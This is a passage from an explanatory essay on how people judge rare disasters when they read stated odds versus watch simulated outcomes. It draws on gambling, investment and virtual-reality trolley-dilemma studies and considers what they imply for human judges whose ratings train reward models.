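Their preferences changed too. After seeing one chest at a time, people preferred steadier payoffs when a chest mostly brought gains and more variable ones when it mostly brought losses, as they tend to when choosing from descriptions. In the mixed task, these preferences reversed. The researchers found both patterns in an initial study and a preregistered replication. These preferences concern how much payoffs vary, not rare outcomes in particular.

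The proposed explanation is that people need to remember the separate outcomes to respond to risk. Suppose a second 100 dollars is worth less to someone than the first. If she knows that a chest pays either 0 or 200, she can see it is worth less to her than a sure 100. If she remembers only that the chest pays 100 on average, the two look the same. The two tasks differed in other ways, though, since only the mixed task had people choose while they learned. People whose learning suffered more from the mixing also showed a larger shift in preferences, but the correlation was weak (0.11).

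### What to expect from many simulated runs

Nobody has tested these explanations on people who watch simulated futures. A run of the floating town also gives a judge far more to remember than a number on a button. Still, the explanations lead to different expectations about a judge who watches many runs of both the town and the sea wall.

If sampling error is the main cause, then as she watches more runs, her verdict should move towards that of someone who has read the odds and believes them. Fewer judges would have seen no storm at all, provided that the generator produces storms at the right rate. Amplification should also fade, so where the town and the wall are nearly equal in value, she should find the choice harder after a hundred runs than after three because she would be better informed.

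Recency should matter mainly if the judge decides when to stop watching simulations. If she stops and gives her verdict when a storm alarms her, her last run will contain a storm, and she will often overestimate how common storms are. Fixing the number of runs in advance would prevent both biases.

If people also weigh observed odds differently from described ones, some disagreement with readers would remain after any number of runs. That disagreement might depend on the alternative. If the alternative is a wall that is certain to hold, she might weigh storms roughly by how often she saw them, and so less heavily than a reader does. If the wall can fail too, she might overweight both disasters, as readers do. The lower sensitivity to probability that Kellen and colleagues found would matter little for rare storms, because it mainly makes people respond less to the difference between middling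 chances, such as 40 storms in a hundred runs and 60. Asking her how many storms she saw would test what she had learned, but if Camilleri and Newell are right, a correct answer wouldn't show that she had used it to choose.

The order of the runs could matter as well. The treasure-chest results suggest that alternating between the town and the wall could leave a judge with little more than an average impression of each. Showing her all the runs of one future before starting on the other might give her a better grasp of how good and how bad each could be.

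## What do judges learn about rare disasters from a few simulated futures?

A judge who watches twenty runs of a future learns a good deal about how it usually goes. What she learns about a rare disaster depends mainly on whether one happens in those runs, and that chance is easy to calculate.

### How many runs it takes to see a disaster

Suppose a disaster has a probability p of happening in any single run. Each run then has a probability of 1 − p of passing without it. If the runs are independent, so that what happens in one has no effect on the next, we multiply that number by itself once for every run:

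P(no disaster in n runs) = (1 − p)^n

With p at 1% and 20 runs, this is 0.99^20, or 82%. About four judges in five would watch all 20 runs and see no disaster. Solving the formula for n gives the number of runs a judge needs for a chance c of seeing at least one:

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance of disaster in each run | Judges who see none in 20 runs | Runs for an even chance of seeing one | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
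|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 14 | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 693 | 2,995 |

For small p, a judge needs about 0.7/p runs for an even chance of seeing at least one disaster, and about 3/p for a 95% chance. If each run takes an hour, watching 299 runs of one future would take her about seven and a half working weeks, and she would still need to watch the other future. Cutting each run to five minutes would reduce this to about 25 hours per future. No number of runs is enough if the generator never produces disasters.

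Hertwig and Wulff give a medical example of a much rarer event. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella causes a seizure with fever in as few as 2 of every 10,000 children. A doctor would have to give 3,466 doses for a 50% chance of seeing at least one such seizure, and 23,024 doses for a 99% chance. (The caption to their graph gives the rate as 2 in 100,000, but this is a misprint, since the dose numbers fit 2 in 10,000.) A doctor who relied only on her own experience could vaccinate children for years and reasonably think that the side effect never happens.

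A careful judge might allow for disasters she hasn't seen, for example by using Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event that has happened k times in n trials as (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 runs without a disaster, this gives 1/22, or 4.5%, well above the true 1%. But she can only apply the rule to a disaster she has thought of, and it doesn't estimate how bad that disaster would be. Twenty runs also don't narrow down the chance of disaster much. Even if it were 14% per run, one judge in twenty would see none.

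### A worked example with two futures

In this example, the figures are invented and judges value every point equally. Future A is certain to be worth 3 points. Future B has a 99% chance of being worth 4 points and a 1% chance of a large loss.

Suppose the loss is 200. B's expected value is then 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 200 = 1.96, which is less than A's 3. Each judge watches 20 runs of B and judges it by the average outcome. The 82% who see no disaster prefer B, because their average is 4. The other 18% see at least one disaster, so their average is −6.2 or lower and they prefer A. A reward model fitted to these votes scores B about 1.5 higher than A, even though B is the worse future.

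Suppose the loss is only 50. B's expected value rises to 3.46, so B is better, and 82% of the judges again prefer it. The majority is right this time, but the judges haven't responded to the smaller loss, since most of them never saw a loss.

A reader who knows the odds gives the disaster too much weight instead. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for losses, she treats a stated chance of 1% as about 4%. If she gives the remaining 96% of the weight to the ordinary outcome and the loss is 50, B is worth 0.96 × 4 − 0.04 × 50 = 1.84 to her, so she turns it down even though it is the better future.

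| Loss in the disaster | Expected value of B | Better future | Votes for B after 20 runs | Value of B to the reader | Reader's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.46 | B | 82% | 1.84 | A |
| 200 | 1.96 | A | 82% | −4.16 | A |
| 10,000 | −96.04 | A | 82% | −396.16 | A |

Each medium therefore fails in one of the two original cases, but watching the runs can lead to much larger mistakes. The reader wrongly rejects B when the loss is between 21 and 96, and she gives up at most about 0.75 points of expected value. Most of those who watched the runs choose wrongly whenever the loss is above 96, and there is no upper limit on the expected value they give up. At a loss of 10,000, they choose a future that is 99 points worse, and the reward model still learns the same 1.5 in its favour.

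This is a fairly strong reason to prefer text when a rare disaster could be enormous, as long as the writer has thought of the disaster and has its odds roughly right. It is a weaker reason when disasters are moderate, because a community that read about a hundred slightly risky improvements and rejected them all would suffer the smaller loss, a missed improvement, a hundred times.

Watching more runs helps. If each judge watched 299 runs, about 80% would reject B at a loss of 200 and about 92% would accept it at a loss of 50, so their votes would then depend on how bad the disaster is. Real judges would follow this pattern less closely, because some would suspect a hidden catastrophe after 20 pleasant runs and others would lose count long before the 299th.

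### Judges who do see the disaster

The 18% of judges who see a disaster in 20 runs, by contrast, see disasters more often than they really happen. Nine in ten of these judges see exactly one, which is a rate of 5%, five times the true rate. When the loss is 50, seeing one disaster is enough to make them reject the better future, even if they correctly add up what they saw.

Judges may also stop looking after an early bad outcome. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove lid and may then avoid even cold ones. People who avoid an option never get the good outcomes that would have corrected their impression of it. Impressions formed by early good luck don't last in the same way, because people return to the option and learn more about it.

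If judges can choose which future to run next, a judge whose third run of the floating town ends with broken moorings may spend the rest of the session running the sea wall future instead. She will then have seen a disaster in one of her three runs of the floating town. Fixing the number of runs of each future would also prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a frightening run from counting for more than a dull one. Hertwig and Wulff cite experiments in which extreme losses disproportionately influenced people who had experienced them, and evidence that people who lived through the Great Depression took fewer financial risks afterwards.

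The effect can fade. In a study of young drivers that Hertwig and Wulff describe, rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns became less common after a severe collision and stayed that way for at least two months. In the third month they increased again, though not to the earlier level. The collision may have lost some of its influence as the drivers accumulated safe trips. Something similar may happen over generations. Research on 1,300 settlements found that people moved to safer ground after major floods, but that the second generation moved back towards the river.

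The timing of a verdict could therefore matter a good deal. A judge who gives hers right after a simulated storm may put more weight on storms than she would a week later or after ten more calm runs. It isn't obvious which timing is better, because she may exaggerate the storm at first and later start to forget something that ought to count.

### Where simulated outcomes improve judgment

The problems described so far arise when outcomes are rare and people see only a few runs. When outcomes are more common, simulation can teach people things that a description does not convey.

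In *Sequentially Simulated Outcomes*, Hogarth and Soyer (2011) distinguish "kind" experience, which is a valid guide to the odds, from "wicked" experience, which is misleading. They call a description transparent if people understand it well. A transparent description is better than wicked experience. Their experiments tested whether kind experience is better than a description that isn't transparent.

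The first experiment used seven well-known probability problems, including the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door and offers her the chance to switch. Switching wins two times in three, but most people who read the problem think it makes no difference. Participants answered the problems with and without the chance to simulate outcomes one at a time. In a second experiment, they had to judge investments by interpreting the results of a regression, a statistical estimate of how one quantity changes with another.

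In both experiments, even people with no statistical training made accurate judgments after simulating the outcomes, and many preferred to get the information that way. *Experiencing simulated outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2010), an earlier version of the work, bases the approach on the idea that people are very good at tracking how often things happen when they see them in sequence. The researchers could also compare the same person's answers with and without simulation, so differences between groups can't explain the improvement.

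Training in statistics doesn't remove the need for this kind of help. In *Using simulated experience to make sense of big data*, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) asked 257 economics scholars to make judgments and predictions, and concluded that descriptions can mislead even the most knowledgeable people. In *Communicating forecasts*, Hogarth and Soyer (2015) advise forecasters to give decision-makers a simulation model instead of a probability distribution, so that they can see for themselves how often each outcome occurs. In their experiments, simulation improved people's inferences, and both statistically sophisticated and naive participants preferred it to an analytic description.

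These results are encouraging for the use of simulation, but they depend on feedback being "plentiful" and "unbiased", the condition given in *Communicating forecasts*. Twenty plays of the Monty Hall problem meet it well enough, because about 91% of people who always switched would win more often than they lost. Twenty runs are far too few for a disaster with a 1% chance of happening. For the floating town, this suggests that a judge who experienced 20 random mornings in simulation could learn how often the ferry is late, but almost nothing about the moorings. If the ferry is late on 30% of mornings, fewer than one judge in a thousand would see no delays in 20 mornings.

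The problems also have correct answers, so the experiments tested whether people could work out what would happen, not whether they could judge how good the outcome would be.

### Simulated investments

Investment experiments are closer to the judgment of futures, because people must decide how much risk to accept. *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays* (Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley, 2013) compared four ways of informing people about a risky fund and a risk-free one: a numerical description, sampled outcomes, a graph, and a "risk tool" that combined these formats. Users of the risk tool put more money into the risky fund, thought it less risky, and felt better informed and more confident.

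Users of the risk tool drew 14.5 outcomes on average. The computer then added eight more and built up the whole distribution on the screen. Sampling alone would have left many users with an unrepresentative set of outcomes, as in the button tasks.

Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2015), in *Improving Investment Decisions with Simulated Experience*, dealt with this by making everyone draw 130 times. They ran a base experiment and several variations with 535 students at the University of Zurich. The students chose among five products: a risk-free one that paid 3.6%, three that protected all or most of the investment, and a stock index with no protection. The index returned 8.2% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 18% (a measure of how widely returns vary). Each student read about the index and the products, chose a product, then drew 30 yearly returns from the index and 20 for each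 product before choosing again.

In the base experiment, 51.4% of the 105 students changed their choice after the simulation: 35.2% moved to a riskier product and 16.2% to a safer one. The students felt slightly better informed and were about as satisfied with their results as before, although they had taken more risk. Removing instructions that might have hinted at the expected answer did not weaken the shift toward risk, nor did adding a detailed bar chart of the returns to the description. With the bar chart, students no longer felt better informed after the simulation.

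Whether the students' riskier choices were better depends on what they had learned. Bradbury and colleagues asked them to estimate the chances of various yearly returns from the index, once after reading and once after the 30 draws.

| Return over one year | True chance | Median estimate after reading | Median estimate after 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 23.3% | 35% | 25% |
| Loss of more than 10% | 16.7% | 20% | 15% |
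| Loss of more than 20% | 9.4% | 10% | 5% |
| Gain of more than 10% | 50.2% | 23% | 30% |
| Gain of more than 20% | 25.6% | 10% | 15% |

Most of these estimates improved. After reading, students were too pessimistic about ordinary losses and much too pessimistic about gains, so it was sensible to take more risk after the draws. But the median estimate for the rarest loss was nearly right after reading and fell to about half the true figure after the draws. The average individual error still shrank, from 8.6 percentage points to 6.0, because fewer students gave wildly wrong answers.

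Unlucky sampling doesn't explain the fall in the median. In 30 draws, the typical student would have seen three losses of more than 20%, or 10% of her sample, and only about one in twenty students would have seen none. The students may have remembered too few of these losses, or picked 5% as a round number for something uncommon. Whatever the reason, an improvement in average accuracy can hide a worse estimate of how likely the worst outcome is.

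Later evidence is less favourable to simulation. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger found in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?* (2017) that simulations seem to change how people see a risk in the short term, but not how they invest in the longer term. In *Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?* (2024), Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff rebuilt the four tools from 2013 with feedback from the original study's first author, and tested them in four preregistered studies with 3,804 people. Participants divided money between a stock and a safe deposit over 20 periods. In the first study, they put between 50% and 55% into the stock whichever tool they had used, and 52% if they had used none. The tools didn't change how risky people thought the stock was, either.

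The second study added a rare disaster. In each period, the stock had a 2% chance of a crash that wiped out about 70% of its value, so on average it was a worse investment than the deposit. People who had read a description put 47% of their money into the stock, compared with 52% for those who had sampled single outcomes and 56% for those who had used the risk tool. Lejarraga and colleagues take this as a sign that the description was better at revealing a large but rare loss.

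The difference is small, and it may have another cause. People who read the description were told that £100 in the stock would grow to an expected £115.43, while the deposit was certain to grow to £117.91. They could therefore see that the stock was worse on average without thinking about a crash. People's first allocations after using a tool also did not differ between the tools.

People who experienced the crash reacted to it. After a crash, those with at least half their money in the stock cut their investment 2.4 times as often as they raised it, compared with 1.2 times as often after losses in general. But about two thirds of people would get through 20 periods without a crash. The most cautious group, with 40% in the stock, had both invested for 20 periods and read the description.

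Together, the investment studies give only modest support to the idea that simulation improves decisions about risk. Simulation seems to correct exaggerated fears of ordinary losses, at least for a while. For rare and severe losses, there is no good evidence that it works better than text, and some evidence that it works worse.

### Showing disasters more often than they happen

A designer could make up for the rarity of disasters by simulating them more often than they would really occur and then correcting for the higher frequency, which statisticians call importance sampling. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argue in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* that the human mind does something similar.

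Someone could make a decision by imagining a few of its possible consequences. If she imagines outcomes in proportion to their real probabilities, she does badly. In Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, she would need to imagine 51 games to be 99.99% sure of declining to play. For a disaster with a one-in-a-million chance, she would need to imagine almost 700,000 outcomes to have an even chance of considering it. If the disaster's value is minus a billion and nothing else matters much, the expected loss is 1,000, and someone who imagines only a few outcomes would nearly always accept that loss without noticing it.

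Importance sampling draws each outcome o with a different probability, q(o), and multiplies its value by the weight p(o)/q(o), where p(o) is its true probability. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights gives an estimate of the expected value. To make the estimate vary as little as possible, one should choose

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − E[u]|

where u(o) is the outcome's value, E[u] is the expected value, and ∝ means "in proportion to". An outcome should appear more often if it is likely, and also if its value is far from the average. Lieder and colleagues call their model of how people do this utility-weighted sampling.

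For Future B with a loss of 200, the ordinary outcome is 2.04 points above the expected value and the disaster is 201.96 points below it. Multiplying each distance by the outcome's probability gives 2.02 in both cases, so the designer should show the disaster in half of the runs. The same even split applies to any future with only two possible outcomes, however rare or terrible one of them is.

Each disaster then gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary run a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If a judge sees ten of each, the corrected average is

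(10 × 0.02 × (−200) + 10 × 1.98 × 4) / 20 = 1.96

which is B's true expected value. If chance decides how many of her 20 runs contain a disaster, the corrected average still points to the better future for 94% of judges, whether the loss is 200 or 50. Without the change, 18% of judges get the first case right and 82% the second.

Someone still has to apply the weights, and a judge who has watched ten towns break up can't be expected to count each one as a hundredth of a calm run. The designer could instead ask her to rate every run separately and then weight the ratings. But this works only if she reports how good or bad each run was. If she just says whether she prefers each run to Future A, she will choose B in every calm run and A in every disaster. Weighted by the true odds, that is 99 votes to 1 for B, and a reward model would learn a difference of 4.6 in B's favour, three times the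 original error.

A short rating scale has much the same defect. On a scale from 1 to 7, a judge might give Future A a 5, a calm run of B a 6 and the disaster a 1. B's weighted average is then 5.95, which is higher than A's 5 because the scale cannot represent an outcome 200 points below zero.

If utility-weighted sampling is right, the judge's memory may also exaggerate disasters before anyone asks for a rating. In the model, the strength of a memory depends on how far the outcome was from what the person is used to. A gambler who has lost a dollar 1,345 times and won a thousand dollars once may find the win about as easy to recall as all the losses. When she decides whether to play again, she recalls a few outcomes and only partly corrects for extreme ones being easier to recall. Her estimate leans towards extremes, but it varies much less than one based on a few typical memories, and on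 balance her decisions are better.

Lieder and colleagues report that the model reproduces known patterns in memory, in choices from experience and in choices from description. They also confirmed a new prediction, that people overestimate an event's frequency more when the event seems more extreme. If they are right, a judge's overweighting of a disaster is partly a side effect of considering it at all. This justifies overweighting better for someone imagining an open-ended future than for someone reading about Future B, which has only two outcomes and needs no sampling. Overweighting also doesn't help the 82% of judges who saw no disaster, since they have none to recall. A judge who saw disasters in half her runs already has a sample that overrepresents them, and she would exaggerate them further if she gave a single overall verdict from memory. This is another reason to collect a rating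 after each run.

Finally, the designer must know the true odds to correct for the false ones. If he believes the disaster has a 1% chance when it really has a 0.1% chance, the corrected ratings will put B at 1.96 instead of 3.80, and an AI trained on them will learn to avoid the better future. Even perfectly accurate ratings may not reveal the mistake, because the probability came from the designer's estimate and not from anything the judges saw.

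## What happens when people get both a description and experience?

Experiments with gambles suggest that people who get both a description and experience often let what they have seen override what they have read. The same could happen to a judge who reads that a storm has a 5% chance of happening and then watches the town in a simulation. Using both text and simulation works only if she combines what she learns from each.

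### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff distinguish between people who have a description of a risk, experience of it, both, or neither. In their example, again the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, a first-time parent has only descriptions, so it matters a great deal which risks those descriptions mention. If readers overweight rare outcomes, a page that lists only the seizures makes the vaccine look worse than it is. If the page also gives the risk of rubella to unborn children, readers will overweight both risks, and the seizures will no longer stand out. By the same reasoning, a summary that gives the chance of the moorings breaking should also give the chance of the sea wall failing.

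A doctor who relies only on the vaccinations she has given has experience, while a colleague who also reads the statistics has both experience and a description. The researchers in Wuhan who saw the first cases of Covid-19 had neither, and could only reason by analogy with diseases they knew. Someone judging a future with floating towns is closer to the researchers' position than she may realise, because nobody has lived in such a town, and both the text and the simulation rest on someone's estimates.

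Hertwig and Wulff think experience often takes precedence over description when people have both. One reason is that people usually take risks without being harmed. On their simplified assumptions about syphilis in the United States, someone would need 6,418 sexual partners to have an even chance of catching it, so most people's experience seems to contradict the warnings. Vesuvius last erupted in 1944, and nearly 800,000 people live in the zone most exposed to it despite volcanologists' warnings and offers of cash to leave. But they also have homes and jobs there, so experiments are a better test of whether experience outweighs warnings.

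### When the odds stay on the screen

In *From Anomalies to Forecasts* (2017), Erev, Ert and colleagues gave people both the stated odds and experience of the same gambles. They collected 14 known anomalies, most of them patterns of failing to choose the option with the higher expected payoff, and wrote 30 problems to reproduce them. Each of 125 students faced every problem 25 times. For the first five choices in each problem, the students had only the stated odds. From the sixth choice on, they also saw what both options had paid.

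All 14 anomalies appeared, but most of those known from described gambles disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback.

| Gamble | Sure alternative | Took the gamble before feedback | Took the gamble with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | win 3 | 42% | 60% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | lose 3 | 49% | 40% |
| 5% chance of winning 20 | win 1 | 39% | 33% |
| 1% chance of winning 101, otherwise 1 | win 2 | 55% | 43% |

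In the last two rows, the options have the same expected value, so neither choice is a mistake, but feedback made the rare win less attractive. In 63% of choices made with feedback, students also preferred a 5% chance of losing 20 to a sure loss of 1. Of these problems, this one is roughly the closest to the storm.

The students still used the odds to some extent. They continued to prefer a sure 19 points to a gamble that paid 20 nine times in ten and otherwise lost 20. The sure option was worth three points more on average.

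Erev and colleagues explain the results without a weighting curve. In their model, people are sensitive to expected value but also rely on small samples of outcomes, and feedback makes them more eager to avoid regretting that the other option paid more in that round. An option with a rare disaster usually pays more than the alternative, so choosing it seldom leads to regret. Feedback therefore helped students when the better option also paid more in most rounds, but could mislead them when it didn't. They tested the approach by inviting others to predict the results of a new experiment. The 12 best of the 25 entries were all variants of their model.

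The students chose repeatedly for money, whereas a judge would watch some runs and give one verdict. She would have less reason to worry about regretting each run, so feedback might affect her less.

### Warnings before and after safe experience

Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether a warning has the same effect before and after experience, as it would if people simply added it to what they had seen. People chose between two buttons 100 times. The safe button always paid 10 cents. The risky one paid 13 cents, except for a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 15 dollars. One group read a warning that gave this chance before starting. The other group read it after 50 choices, with a note that it had been true all along.

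The researchers compared the groups over the last 50 choices, when everyone had read the warning.

| Study | Participants | Risky choices after an early warning | Risky choices after a late warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both buttons' payoffs shown | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| The same, with any loss revealed only at the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |

An initial study found a weaker difference in the same direction among 62 people who saw only the payoffs of the buttons they pressed. Showing people the payoffs of both buttons ruled out the explanation that those with an early warning had seen fewer good outcomes from the risky button. In the first study in the table, the researchers excluded the few people who saw the loss. They could keep everyone in the second because nobody could see the loss during the task.

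Habit explains part of the difference, because people tended to repeat their earlier choices and the late group had been choosing the risky button for 50 rounds. Barron and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of the difference came from a more lasting difference in people's willingness to take the risk. The distinction matters for judges who only watch, because they have no earlier choices to repeat.

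Prescriptions for the stomach drug cisapride followed a similar pattern. After US regulators added their strongest warning to its label, use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. (Repeat users may also have had more to gain from the drug.)

The early warning had more influence, but that doesn't show it led to better decisions, because it made people earn less on average. The risky button was worth an average of 11.5 cents per press, so someone who cared only about expected value should have pressed it every time.

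A late description can also work, as it did for people in Lejarraga and colleagues' study who read about the stock only after investing in it. Unlike the warning in the button task, the description gave them a good reason to switch.

### News of disasters elsewhere

People also learn about disasters that happen to others. Psychologist Ben Newell described an experiment on this in a 2015 article on the website of his university, UNSW, and published the full study with colleagues in 2016. Participants chose 400 times where to live in a simulated world of three villages. One group learned only about disasters that hit their own house, another about any in their village, and a third about disasters in every village. The third group took the most risk. Newell attributes this to the full reports, which kept reminding them that usually nothing bad happens in the risky places.

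*The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) describes the task in more detail. Participants earned about 10 points a round in the safe village and about 15 in either risky village, but lost about 541 if a disaster hit their house. In one risky village, disasters came in 10% of rounds and hit 9% of houses. In the other, they came in 1% of rounds and hit 90% of houses. Each house in the risky villages therefore faced the same 0.9% risk per round, and all three villages were worth about 10 points a round on average. For half the experiment, the damage rose to 819 points, which cut the average value of the risky villages to about 7.5. These figures stayed on the screen throughout.

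The surprising result about extra information may not be reliable. The two original experiments had 60 participants each, according to Liang and colleagues. A registered replication, in which researchers commit to their plan in advance, had 242 participants and did not find the effect. The 2016 study alone is not enough reason to assume that showing judges more calm runs makes them bolder.

The pooled data from seven experiments with 841 people are more informative. People chose the risky villages 48% of the time even when those villages were worth a quarter less than the safe one. So stating the odds clearly and keeping them on display wasn't enough to make most people consistently avoid the worse options. But every group that saw the odds also got experience, so the data don't show that experience caused those choices.

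People were much more likely to move after a disaster hit their own house than after one that hit only their neighbours. Large, rare disasters also drove more people out of a village than small, frequent ones, even though each house faced the same risk. If people react similarly in simulated towns, a judge's reaction to the storm could depend on whether it sinks her own flat or one across the harbour, even if she knows the odds.

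### One option described, the other sampled

In the experiments described so far, people got both kinds of information about the same option. A judge might instead read about one option, the sea wall, and watch simulations of another, the floating town. Tiede and colleagues gave people this kind of mixed choice between gambles and found no clear difference in how people weighted the two kinds of information. Their laboratory experiment had 219 participants and their online one had 248, and each participant made 112 choices.

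On their estimates, which use the same weighting curve as Tversky and Kahneman's, an outcome with a stated or observed frequency of 5% would get these weights:

| Format | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both described | 8% | 10% |
| Both sampled | 13% | 14% |
| One of each: the described gamble | 10% | 9% |
| One of each: the sampled gamble | 12% | 11% |

People overweighted the rare outcome in every case, but more when both gambles were sampled than when both were described. When one gamble was described and the other sampled, the difference in overweighting between them was small enough to be due to chance. A model with a single weighting curve for both gambles also fitted the choices better than one with two curves.

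The evidence that people treated payoffs alike is even stronger. In the laboratory, sensitivity to differences in payoffs was 0.80 when both gambles were described and 1.11 when both were sampled. With one of each, it was 1.00 for the described gamble and 1.01 for the sampled one. The estimates for probability are much less precise. People probably weighted the probabilities of described and sampled gambles alike, but in the online experiment the difference could have been as large as the one between the group that saw only descriptions and the group that only sampled.

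If the same happens with futures, the way an experimenter assigns the media could affect her results. If some judges read about both the town and the wall while others watch simulations of both, the two groups might disagree. If every judge instead reads about one future and watches a simulation of the other, the difference could largely disappear, because each judge puts both futures into a common form to compare them. The experimenter might then wrongly conclude that the medium doesn't matter. The common form may not be accurate either, since the weights in the mixed condition were mostly a compromise between those in the other two.

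There are several reasons not to rely on this. People in the mixed condition sampled a lot, with a median of 19 draws from the sampled gamble in the laboratory and 15 online. When Tiede and colleagues simulated choices with fewer draws, a gap in how often people favour rare outcomes grew from 1.5 percentage points with 20 draws to 4.9 with five. They also cite a 2023 study by Garcia and colleagues in which people learned about one option through feedback before they saw a description of the other. Its results suggest that people may neglect the experienced option and judge only by the described one. All these results come from gambles, so they cannot show whether people put a page of text and an hour in a headset into a common form.

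### Choices for the designer

Anyone designing a mixed procedure must first decide when to state the odds. The odds probably have more influence if they are stated before the runs. That helps if calm runs might otherwise make the judge forget the storm, but it could also preserve a reader's tendency to overweight it.

The order of the runs may matter too. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) varied how often good or extreme outcomes appeared early on and found no lasting effect on the choices of 382 students. In another experiment, with 390 people, an extra option with more extreme payoffs influenced choices between the other options only if it appeared early. A misleading frequency in the first few runs may therefore wear off, but those runs could still set the judge's sense of how good or bad an outcome can be. This is a reason to tell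 her about the worst outcome before she watches any ordinary ones.

The designer must also tell the judge how the runs relate to the stated odds. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that the engineers' 5% estimate is right and that there is no risk. After 14 calm runs of a real town, she could reasonably lower her confidence in the estimate from one half to about one third. But if the designer set the simulator to produce storms in 5% of runs, calm runs are no evidence of whether the engineers were right, and her confidence should stay at one half.

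The evidence is mixed on whether repeating the odds after the runs helps. Liang and colleagues cite work from 2015 in which repeated summaries made people underweight rare outcomes even more. It may work better to have judges work out the frequencies themselves before they give a verdict. In a 2013 experiment that Tiede and colleagues describe, people drew coloured cards and learned only afterwards what each colour was worth, so they had to recall how often each had appeared. They then took risks much as people do when they read the odds.

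The wording of a reminder also matters. Newell recommends describing how risks accumulate over time, because people hear "one in 100 years" and assume the next disaster is a century away. A 5% chance of a storm over thirty years is about 0.17% a year, or one storm in nearly 600 years, which sounds negligible to someone deciding where to live for the next thirty years.

Finally, the designer must decide whether both futures need the same medium. The gambling results suggest that describing one future and simulating the other may be acceptable if the judge compares them directly and has seen many runs. It is riskier if she rates each future separately, as she would have to if the designer showed disasters more often than they occur and corrected for it afterwards. Tiede and colleagues note that people value described and sampled gambles differently when they price them one at a time. If the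 judge got both a written description and a set of runs for each future, she would not have to make the two media comparable herself, but this would take longer and each future would still need an accurate simulation.

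## Do people make different moral choices in virtual reality than on paper?

The gambling experiments mostly changed how people learned the odds. Experiments on moral dilemmas instead change whether people read about a situation or face it in a simulation, while keeping the outcomes fixed and usually certain. If people choose differently, the reason can't be how they weigh rare outcomes, so it must be something else that changes with the medium, such as seeing the victims or having to act.

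The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the best-known dilemma in 1967. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people who read the dilemmas accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man, even though one person dies instead of five in both cases.

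Psychologists call the sacrifice "utilitarian", after the theory that the best act is the one with the best overall consequences. They call the refusal "deontological", after theories that forbid some acts whatever their results. These labels describe choices, and someone can make either choice without holding the theory it is named after.

### Pulling a lever

Patil, Cogoni and colleagues (2014), in *Affective basis of judgment-behavior discrepancy in virtual experiences of moral dilemmas*, gave the same people four lever-type dilemmas both as text and as interactive scenes on an ordinary monitor. The two sessions were 102 days apart on average. They recruited 40 young adults in Italy and analysed the choices of 34, leaving out those with missing or extreme skin-conductance readings. After reading each dilemma, people answered whether it was "appropriate" to sacrifice one person. In the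 scenes, they had ten seconds to press a joystick button, and then they watched the train hit someone.

Participants chose the sacrifice 76% of the time in text and 95% of the time in virtual reality. The order of the sessions seemed to matter. Of the 19 people who read first, 11 made more sacrifices in virtual reality and none made fewer. Of the 15 who started in virtual reality, four made more sacrifices there and one made fewer. Patil and colleagues suggest that a vivid first session influences later answers about a dry text, but not the other way round. The statistical evidence for this is borderline. Of the 18 people whose rate stayed the same, 17 had chosen the sacrifice every time in both media, so their rate could not have risen.

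In *Would you do it?*, Niforatos, Palma and colleagues (2020) found a much smaller difference. Their 30 participants, nearly all students at a Czech university, wore a headset and pulled a virtual lever with a hand gesture. They also answered the same dilemmas on paper, where the question was "Do you pull the lever?", so both media asked for a choice rather than a moral opinion. The five versions had a child, a woman, a man, a soldier or an injured man on the side track.

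People pulled the lever 82% of the time in virtual reality and 76.7% of the time on paper, a difference of eight pulls out of 150. The test statistics imply that only 12 of the 150 pairs of answers differed between the media. In ten of those pairs, the person pulled the lever only in virtual reality, and in the other two, only on paper. The difference was statistically significant, but the test assumes that the 150 pairs are independent, and they came from only 30 people.

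### Pushing a man off a bridge

The footbridge dilemma leaves more room for change, because few people who read it accept pushing the man. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) gave 20 people headsets that showed them standing on a bridge behind a large man. A voice warned them of the train, then told them that they could save the five people on the track by pushing the man, and that the choice was theirs. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, while the five shouted for help. Another 20 people read the dilemma among nine others and had ten seconds to answer each question about it.

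In virtual reality, 14 of the 20 people (70%) pushed the man. Among the readers, four said pushing was morally acceptable and two said they would do it. Heart rates rose more in the virtual dilemma than among readers, and more than in a control task in which people pushed a virtual object, so the novelty of the headset doesn't explain the whole rise. With only 20 people, the 70% is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 48% to 85%), but even the low end is far above either figure for the readers.

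Terbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality*, asked 107 people to explain their choices after facing a dilemma on paper or in a headset. After the paper version, people more often cited abstract principles and consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law. After the virtual reality version, they more often mentioned what would happen to the people in the scene. Part of this difference may come from the choices themselves, since someone who has just pushed a man will probably give different reasons from someone who refused.

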